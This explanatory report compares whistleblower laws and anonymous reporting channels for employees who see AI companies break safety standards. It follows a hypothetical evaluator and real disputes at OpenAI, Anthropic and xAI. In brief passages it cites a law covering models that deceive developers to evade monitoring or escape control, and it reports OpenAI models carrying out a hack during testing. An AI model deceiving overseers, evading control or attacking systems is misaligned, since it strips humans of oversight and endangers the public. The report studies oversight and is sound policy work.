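# Anonymous reporting channels and whistleblower protection for AI safety-standard violations

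## Safety standards, violations and the people who see them

An AI safety standard is a written requirement for building, testing, securing or releasing an AI system. Employees of AI companies are often the first to learn that their employer has broken one, because few other people can open the test logs and internal messages that contain the evidence. An employee who passes this knowledge on is a reporter, whether or not the law would call them a whistleblower. Reporters risk retaliation, which can mean dismissal, demotion, loss of equity, or blacklisting among the few companies that hire for the same work. Aviation and construction have independent schemes that collect reports from many employers and publish the lessons without names. AI has no known equivalent. A professional body, such as an engineering institution, could run one. Professional bodies are membership organisations of practitioners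 that set rules of conduct and often help write standards.

### Where the standards come from

Legislatures, standards bodies and AI companies all write AI safety standards. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have also enacted oversight of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

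ETSI is a standards body, where companies, governments and researchers agree on technical requirements. Its European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and to keep an audit trail. A company that releases a model before its security tests have run violates the testing requirement. Encouraging employees to report security risks is only a recommendation. A standard like this legally binds a company only where a law or contract requires the company to follow it.

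A company's own safety framework is a published policy that typically sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, which results call for extra safeguards, and when it would pause. xAI published its framework in August 2025 and, according to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, violated it soon afterwards by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. A few months earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had pointed out that releasing a model against the company's own safety protocol might not break any existing law. SB 53 now requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to comply with the framework they publish, and it prohibits them from making materially false statements about their compliance.

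It can still be hard to settle whether a company has broken its framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only when such a model could also operate independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

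AI companies' safety frameworks are often loosely worded. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept a commitment, so a reporter may be certain of the facts but unsure whether they amount to a violation.

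### Lawful risks

A violation breaks a written requirement, but some of the most serious dangers in AI may be lawful risks, which no requirement forbids. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require that death, injury or catastrophic harm has already happened.

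In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation carried out a hack that alarmed safety experts. Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development. If they are right and OpenAI continued development, the violation would be its failure to pause rather than the hack itself.

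Other worries are not about a particular event. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Such a fear can be well founded even if every company involved complies with every rule. Many near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, also break no rules. A reporting scheme that accepted only violations would exclude these fears and near misses. That seems a mistake if the scheme is meant to improve standards, because a danger that breaks no rule may be the best sign that a standard is missing.

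### Why outsiders rarely see a violation

People outside a company can see some violations. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits, and Fortune (2025) reported the omission as an apparent breach of promises to governments.

A different case is harder to spot. An evaluator works on a 40-person team that runs dangerous-capability tests at an AI company. These tests measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator learns that somebody cut one test short and recorded it as complete. The company's public summary lists the test among those it ran, and nothing in the summary looks wrong.

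Whether this shortcut is a violation depends on the framework's wording and the company's size. If the framework commits the company to the full test and the company is large enough for that part of SB 53 to apply, the shortcut breaks both the framework and the law. The public summary may be a second breach, unless the statement was reasonable and the company made it in good faith. If the framework promises only the testing that the company finds appropriate, the same shortcut may be lawful.

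Outsiders would have little chance of finding out about a violation. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most of what the public learns about AI developers' practices is what the developers choose or are required to disclose. They cite a 2024 index of public transparency in which major developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how they reduce them. SB 53 has since required more disclosure, but it requires only summaries of risk assessments, allows redactions for trade secrets and security, and exempts incident reports from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030, but that requirement was removed to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

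A lapse at Anthropic shows how long a problem can go unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of flagged conversations, so the company's own reviewers had no flagged conversations to check. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 missed the gap. The public learned of it in August because the company disclosed it, along with a review that had found no clearly concerning misuse.

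Direct questions do not always get full answers. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic about incidents during model testing, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that the company had not fully answered. These included whether the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones, and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it beforehand.

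That leaves the people close to the work, including contractors and suppliers as well as employees. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were using models outside their assigned work, a separate problem on the same platforms. But insiders may stay silent, and *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives two reasons: they feel torn between their values and their loyalty, and they fear the consequences.

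### Who can receive a report

The evaluator has at least six places to go.

| Recipient | What it can do with a report | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Rerun the test, correct the record, delay the release | May have ordered the shortcut, and can often guess who complained |
| Board of directors | Question executives, order a review, replace managers | Often works part-time and relies on what management tells it |
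| Regulator or attorney general | Demand documents, investigate, seek penalties | Needs a possible breach of a law it enforces |
| Professional body | Discipline its members, compare cases across companies, press for a change to a standard | Cannot compel a company to produce evidence |
| Support organisation | Explain the legal position, find a lawyer, help choose a recipient | Cannot investigate the company or fix the problem |
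| Press | Publish, and so put pressure on the company and on lawmakers | Cannot compel evidence, and a story may contain clues to its source |

Some companies also have an ethics board. Schuett and colleagues suggest it could take a case to the directors' risk committee, or advise the person who reported it on getting legal help and on going to a government agency or the press. They find the idea promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse".

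Regulators have the strongest powers. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the state's attorney general had formally demanded evidence from OpenAI. According to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Someone who reports a violation may get no sign that such action is coming. When Nolan asked about the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

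The recipient also affects whether a report is a protected disclosure, meaning one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee. The law's official digest, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), lists the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list professional bodies, support organisations or newspapers, so a report to one of them would need protection from another source.

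### What a report hides, and what it is for

The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows the name and keeps it from everyone else. If the evaluator reports confidentially, the recipient can call back and ask which test it was, how many hours were missing and who else knew. An anonymous report allows such questions only if the channel can carry messages both ways without revealing the evaluator's name. But a recipient who never had the name cannot leak it, and no court can order them to hand it over.

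People often use "anonymous" loosely for three separate kinds of secrecy:

- **The reporter's identity, kept from the company.** This is the main defence against retaliation, and leaving out the name may not achieve it. The evaluator's team has 40 members, but perhaps only five knew that the test had stopped early. Those five are the anonymity set, the group from which the report could have come, judging by everything it reveals.
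- **The reporter's identity, kept from the scheme.** This guards against a careless or dishonest recipient. It also makes it harder to check that the reporter works where the report claims, or that ten reports come from ten people.
- **The company's identity, kept from the public.** A scheme can know exactly which company cut the test short and publish only that "a developer" recorded an unfinished test as complete. Removing the details that would reveal the reporter, the company or the product is de-identification.

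Any one of these three can exist without the others. A journalist may know a source's name, keep it from the company and name the company in the headline. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel, which hides the reporter's identity from the company but gives the public no information. From 2027 the state must also publish yearly anonymised, aggregated reports on incidents, although its officials will know which companies were involved. The three can also interfere with one another. If a published account hides the company's name but includes the date and type of test, the company may recognise itself and start looking for the person who talked.

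How much secrecy a scheme needs depends partly on what it does with its reports. In an enforcement channel a report can lead to investigation and penalties, while in a learning channel the recipients use it to prevent a repetition and do not punish anyone. In the evaluator's case, an enforcement officer would ask who signed the false record and whether the company's public statement was untrue, and someone running a learning channel would ask why the test stopped. Perhaps the team ran out of computing time before a launch date, or the form had no box for "incomplete". Other companies may have the same form. Companies have more reason to cooperate with a learning channel because it carries no penalty, but this also means that a deliberate violation may go unpunished and the public may not learn who was responsible.

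Because there is no AI scheme to examine, there is only indirect evidence on whether a professional body could protect people like the evaluator and also get a testing standard changed. Legal texts set out which reporters have a remedy, but it may come too late to save a career. Known cases leave out everyone who stayed silent. Surveys can include some of those people, though they mostly record what respondents expect they would do. Economic models and experiments can isolate the effect of anonymity or of a reward in settings much simpler than an AI company. Company hotlines and the schemes in aviation, rail and construction have collected real reports for years, from workforces in which one person is usually harder to identify than on a team of 40. Technical tests can measure how easily a report's author can be identified, but not whether the author would trust the channel enough to write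 it.

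## What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower law mostly applies after an employer has retaliated. It may not stop a company from dismissing an evaluator who reported an unfinished test, but it can give the evaluator grounds to sue, and this may deter a company that expects to lose in court. Whether the evaluator has grounds depends on their job, what they reported and to whom.

The table compares five laws in force with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress. Under all six, reporters need reasonable grounds for what they believe, but they do not have to be right.

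| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Main recipients outside the company | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A violation of any law | Government and law enforcement agencies | No specific provision |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A violation of SB 53's AI rules, or a danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities | Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel |
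| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors, current and former | A violation of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, including regulators, courts and legislatures | No provision, though the attorney general accepts them |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and shareholders | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including the AI Act | Designated authorities, and the public in limited cases | Protection applies if someone later identifies the reporter |
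| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health or safety, and some other wrongs | Listed regulators, and others on stricter conditions | No provision |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | AI-related violations of federal law, unaddressed dangers, and security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress | No provision |

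### California

California protects whistleblowers in two ways. The older law, section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 added protections specific to AI and also expanded what employees can report under section 1102.5. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Such a failure is therefore a violation of law, and any employee can report it under section 1102.5, whatever their job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this wider range of reportable problems as SB 53's major success.

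The evaluator's report to the attorney general or a manager is a protected disclosure if the framework promises the full test and the company is large enough for the penalty to apply. (In January 2026 the institute could identify only one company that large, OpenAI.) The evaluator needs only reasonable cause to believe that the framework required the full test, so the loose wording of many frameworks is less of a problem for reporters than it first appears.

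If the framework promises only the testing that the company finds appropriate, the evaluator may have to rely on SB 53's other ground, a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies here. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
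- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons clearly concerns the first route. But if the test is unfinished, nobody knows how dangerous the model is, and a court might not accept that the danger was specific unless the part that ran produced alarming results.

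The Institute for Law & AI also criticizes the threshold for excluding a risk of 49 deaths, and possibly a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over several incidents. A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out does not count, however large. The institute worries that employees who cannot calculate the likely harm will keep quiet.

Only "covered employees" can use the danger ground, and the institute finds that term unclear. A court could limit it to safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks, or extend it to almost anyone responsible for information security. The evaluator, who tests for dangerous capabilities, would probably qualify on either reading, but a contractor doing the same work probably would not, because both layers of California's law cover only employees. This is a large gap, since AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking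 a model to find its weaknesses).

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and all employees. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the last weeks before the bill passed. A California State Assembly committee analysis also lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the newspaper that whistleblowers would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause.

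As enacted, SB 53 protects covered employees who report a violation of the law's AI rules, even if the violation hurt no one. The newspaper's further conclusion, that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred unless they predict a catastrophe, is therefore too harsh. The confusion may come from the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually requires harm. That definition determines what companies must report and helps determine which employees are covered, but it does not limit what those employees may report. The newspaper makes a stronger criticism when it compares SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover safety hazards far smaller than a catastrophe.

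SB 53 makes it fairly easy to prove retaliation, at least on paper. The employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to grant it. It can also award legal fees to an employee who wins. The institute puts the state's own fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which is small for a large developer, though damages from a lawsuit could cost much more.

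SB 53 has the most detailed provision for anonymous reporting of any of the American texts. It requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports and to give covered employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, the company must share each report and the response to it with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses.

SB 53's protection has two weaknesses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but the law's ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53. The law also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who sent a report. The institute expects that companies often could identify the sender, especially if they limit the channel to covered employees, which shrinks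 the anonymity set. In the evaluator's case, that set might already be down to five people.

The institute finds no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality for reports to the state. However, the Labor Code requires officials to keep both the caller's and the employer's identity confidential during the initial review of a call to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. SB 53 allows covered employees to use that hotline and exempts their reports from the public records law. Officials can still pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

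### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53 but has no section protecting employees from retaliation. The original bill had one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that an earlier amendment removed it, and that the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that New York labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

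New York Labor Law Section 740, which the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces in full, covers former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and sets no minimum number of deaths. On these points it is broader than California's law, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes as the strongest among the states.

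Section 740 protects reports of a violation of a "law, rule or regulation", which does not include a company's own framework. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate text. An evaluator in New York who reports the unfinished test in December 2026 may need to rely on the danger ground or find another law that the company has broken, such as one against fraud. A month later, the evaluator could base the same report on the company's violation of its framework.

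New York's requirement to tell the employer first is awkward for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. An employee who reports to a public body is protected only if they first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and gave the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Two of the exceptions might help the evaluator. One applies if the evaluator reasonably believes the supervisor would conceal the evidence, and the other if they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and will not act. The second fits well if the evaluator's manager ordered the shortcut. If the manager doesn't know about it, the evaluator may have to choose between staying anonymous and being sure of protection.

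In September 2026 New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that does not require a name, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Two months later she announced ASSET, a unit whose work will include enforcing the RAISE Act, as *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports. A worker who uses the portal without telling a supervisor may lose the protection of section 740 if the company identifies them and no exception applies.

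An employee who wins under section 740 can get their job back, or pay in place of it, along with lost wages and legal fees. A court can add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer's violation was wilful, malicious or wanton. The employee has two years to sue. Unlike SB 53, the section does not require the employer to meet a "clear and convincing" standard of proof. A court can also make the employee pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact, which might deter some people with good claims.

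### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union built a reporting channel for AI before its protection against retaliation was ready. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office, which enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission accepts reports from anyone professionally connected to such a provider. These people can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

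The AI Office has committed to confirming receipt of a report within seven working days, telling the reporter within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and giving feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Most recipients promise less, but this timetable is still slow if the company plans to release the model the following week.

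People reporting violations have to choose the right form. The AI Office also runs two complaint routes, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that two of the three routes require a name.

On 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Directive dates from 2019 and sets minimum rules that each member state writes into its own law. If an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for justified reasons. The Directive also protects people who report anonymously and are later identified, a situation that none of the American texts addresses directly.

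On the same day, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The firm also notes that providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them. Recording a dangerous-capability test as complete when it was not could breach that duty, so an evaluator employed in the EU who reports it may have a strong claim to protection. A colleague who reports a problem with a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, may have a weaker claim, because the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until December 2027 or later.

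The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the company. This could be a problem for the evaluator, because if officials ask about one particular test, the company may guess that somebody told them about it.

An evaluator in San Francisco could use the EU tool too, but a European directive probably would not help against a dismissal in California. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says that US insiders may qualify for protection under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, and advises them to see a lawyer before they contact the AI Office.

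UK law is older and not specific to AI. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrong, including a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to the health or safety of any individual. There is no minimum amount of harm. Dismissing a worker for such a disclosure is automatically unfair, and compensation is uncapped. The evaluator would have difficulty finding a legal obligation behind the framework. Without one, they would have to argue that the unfinished test made harm likely, or that someone was deliberately concealing one of these kinds of wrong.

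### The federal bill

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private employees. Federal protections cover particular subjects, such as securities fraud, and many concerns about AI fall outside them. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) to fill this gap.

The U.S. Senate bill covers reports of an "AI violation", which it defines as any violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Covered recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member of Congress, the employee's supervisor, and colleagues with authority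 to deal with the problem.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has applied a similar danger test to government employees for decades. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that courts have not read that test as requiring a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), for example, a federal appeals court listed factors such as how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be.

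The evaluator might have less protection under this bill than under California's existing law. Breaking a safety framework that state law enforces is not a violation of federal law, so the evaluator would need to show a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond to a specific danger. An unfinished test may not be enough to show that such a danger existed. The case would be stronger if the evaluator had warned a manager about worrying early results and the manager had released the model anyway.

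An employee who faces retaliation complains first to the Department of Labor, and can take the case to a jury in federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days. An employee who wins gets their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot enforce an agreement to arbitrate the dispute first. Arbitration is private, so a company that uses it can keep a series of retaliation claims out of public view.

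In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them. It is unclear whether the amendment made it into the bill's final text, so AI employees cannot assume they have this protection. Sayidali and colleagues also point to whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, though their praise for it is more qualified.

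### Violation or danger

Lawmakers disagree about whether an employee should have to report a violation of law to be protected or whether reporting a danger should be enough. Before 2022, New York protected employees only if they reported an actual violation that also endangered the public, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers. Employees who were mistaken about the law had no protection, even if the mistake was reasonable. Employees who reported tax evasion or sexual harassment were also unprotected because these did not endanger public health or safety, according to a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. Since January 2022, reporting either a violation or a danger to the public has been enough.

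The main argument for requiring a violation is certainty. An employee can compare the company's conduct with a written rule, and the employer knows in advance what staff may report. But this works only if a relevant rule exists. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who had foreseen the OpenAI hack of summer 2026 and warned the government might have had no protection, because it is unclear what law the company would have been breaking before the hack.

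A danger test covers such a warning, but it requires the employee to judge how likely and how serious the harm would be, and AI risks are often novel and hard to quantify. A law that accepts either test seems best, because the evaluator with the unfinished test is better off with a violation test and the employee who foresaw the hack is better off with a danger test. SB 53 accepts either from covered employees, but its threshold for danger is so high that the danger ground may add little in practice.

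### Objections to broad protection

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower version to the San Francisco Public Press. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies. He also took the companies' fear of losing trade secrets seriously.

The worry about secrets is reasonable, but SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee is a poor way to address it, because the safety staff who remain covered probably know more valuable secrets than most of the people the amendments left out. Limiting who may receive a report protects secrets better. The American texts protect reports to government and inside the company, and none clearly protects an employee who goes straight to the press. Under SB 53, officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets before they pass a report on. The federal Defend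 Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Congress evidently decided that trade secrets could remain protected after this kind of disclosure.

Abuse by employees is harder to rule out. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a report first and then claim retaliation, and under SB 53 the company would need clear and convincing evidence to defend itself. Defending such a claim costs money even when the company wins. The reasonable-belief requirement screens out some weak claims, and New York's rule on legal fees discourages others. SB 53 also leaves companies free to discipline employees for conduct unrelated to the claim. Neither side in the debate over SB 53 seems to have offered figures on how often employees abuse whistleblower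 laws, although states have had such laws for decades.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Employment contracts can discourage reports that the law protects. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Few people would risk that much to test the agreement in court.

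SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. S. 1792 would stop employers from using a contract to remove the bill's protections. In the UK, any term that claims to prevent a protected disclosure is void, and the EU Directive has a similar rule. New York's Section 740 has no clause about such agreements.

Equity is less secure. SB 53 does not mention former employees or the loss of shares, whereas S. 1792 also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". Under one clause in SB 53, a fall in the value of equity does not count as loss of property. This worries the San Francisco Public Press, which reads the clause as preventing a whistleblower from suing to recover such a loss. A more natural reading is that the clause applies to the $1 billion threshold, so that a collapse in a company's share price does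 not by itself count as a catastrophe.

These rules protect employees only when they report to particular recipients. A company might still enforce its agreement against an employee who told anyone else.

### Reports to a professional body

None of the American texts protects a report made only to a professional body. SB 53 and section 1102.5 list government recipients and people inside the company. New York's law covers reports to a "public body", which means a part of government, or to a "supervisor", who must belong to the employer's organisation. S. 1792 lists more recipients, but not professional bodies. If the evaluator told only an engineering institution about the unfinished test, the company could treat the report as a breach of confidentiality and dismiss them, and these laws would probably give them no claim.

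UK law is more permissive, allowing a worker to make a protected disclosure to almost anyone under certain conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. They must also have a reason for going outside the usual channels, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation or an earlier report to the employer. The disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances, and a tribunal has to consider who received it. Disclosure to a professional body that keeps reports confidential would presumably look more reasonable than disclosure to a newspaper, but the evaluator could not be sure of the outcome in advance.

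Reporting to an outside body is safer for a worker if the company has agreed to it. Under UK law, a worker who uses a procedure the employer has authorised has the same protection as one who reports to the employer, even if the procedure sends the report to someone outside the company. The EU Directive likewise allows a third party to run a company's internal channel. A professional body could therefore ask AI companies to name its reporting scheme in their whistleblowing policies, but the companies with the most to hide could refuse.

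In the United States, the evaluator could report to the attorney general as well as to the professional body. The law would protect only the report to the attorney general, and the company could say it was punishing the evaluator for the other one. Legislatures could solve this more dependably by adding approved schemes to their lists of recipients. Until they do, an American scheme would have to rely on keeping its reporters' names secret, because the law would offer them little protection if their names got out.

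### Limits of the legal texts

Anonymity makes it harder to sue for retaliation. Someone who claims retaliation has to connect the punishment with the report, so an anonymous reporter must admit to writing it and then show that the company knew or suspected this. If five people could have sent the report and the company dismisses one of them in a reorganisation, it may be very hard to prove that the company knew or suspected who wrote it. S. 1792 would also require the Department of Labor to notify the employer of any retaliation complaint, so nobody could seek the bill's remedies anonymously.

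A court may have to settle who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. The law may also not last in its present form, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. If a court struck down the duty to follow a published framework, section 1102.5 would remain in force, but the evaluator might no longer have a violation to report.

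The wording of a law also doesn't show whether employees know about it or trust it. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, but an evaluator may read the notice and still say nothing. S. 1792 would forbid blacklisting, yet a company that decides not to hire someone rarely has to give a reason. Even a successful claim can take years, and finding out how often claims succeed requires court and agency records.

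## What happened to AI employees who raised safety concerns

Most of the publicly known cases come from OpenAI, and none closely resembles the evaluator's case. The employees had usually argued for their views openly, often as part of their jobs, and few accused the company of breaking a particular written rule. OpenAI dismissed five of them and says it did so for other reasons.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

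OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

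Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and so risked losing shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues valued the shares at nearly $2 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so.

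The agreements imposed a financial penalty for future criticism. They were not retaliation in the usual sense, because they applied to people who had never reported anything. Publicity saved Kokotajlo's shares, which neither the law nor anonymity had protected. He could attract that publicity only by using his own name.

In August 2024, former employees made the more specific allegation that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures. Of that year's complaints, this one comes closest to a report that a company had broken a safety standard.

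### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. According to VentureBeat, the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, had already added to doubts about the company's safety policies.

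The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could take concerns to the company's board, to regulators, and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In return, they accepted that employees should use such a process before going public.

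"Verifiably" means that employees, or an expert they trust, could confirm that the system hides their identity. Any company can promise not to try to identify the sender of a report, but employees usually have no way to check.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reply that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company pointed out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. This answered only part of the request, since the signatories had described something quite close to a reporting scheme run by a professional body, and a company hotline is not independent.

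Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is a small sample, but it suggests that current employees who are willing to speak may still be unwilling to be identified.

### A complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to the authorities. They alleged that the agreements required employees to give up any right to a whistleblower reward and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal officials. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. It is unclear what the SEC did with the complaint.

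Members of Congress also asked OpenAI, in a letter released by Senator Schatz's office, to explain whether it followed the rules it imposed on its own suppliers. Those rules require suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and channels for reporting concerns without fear of reprisal.

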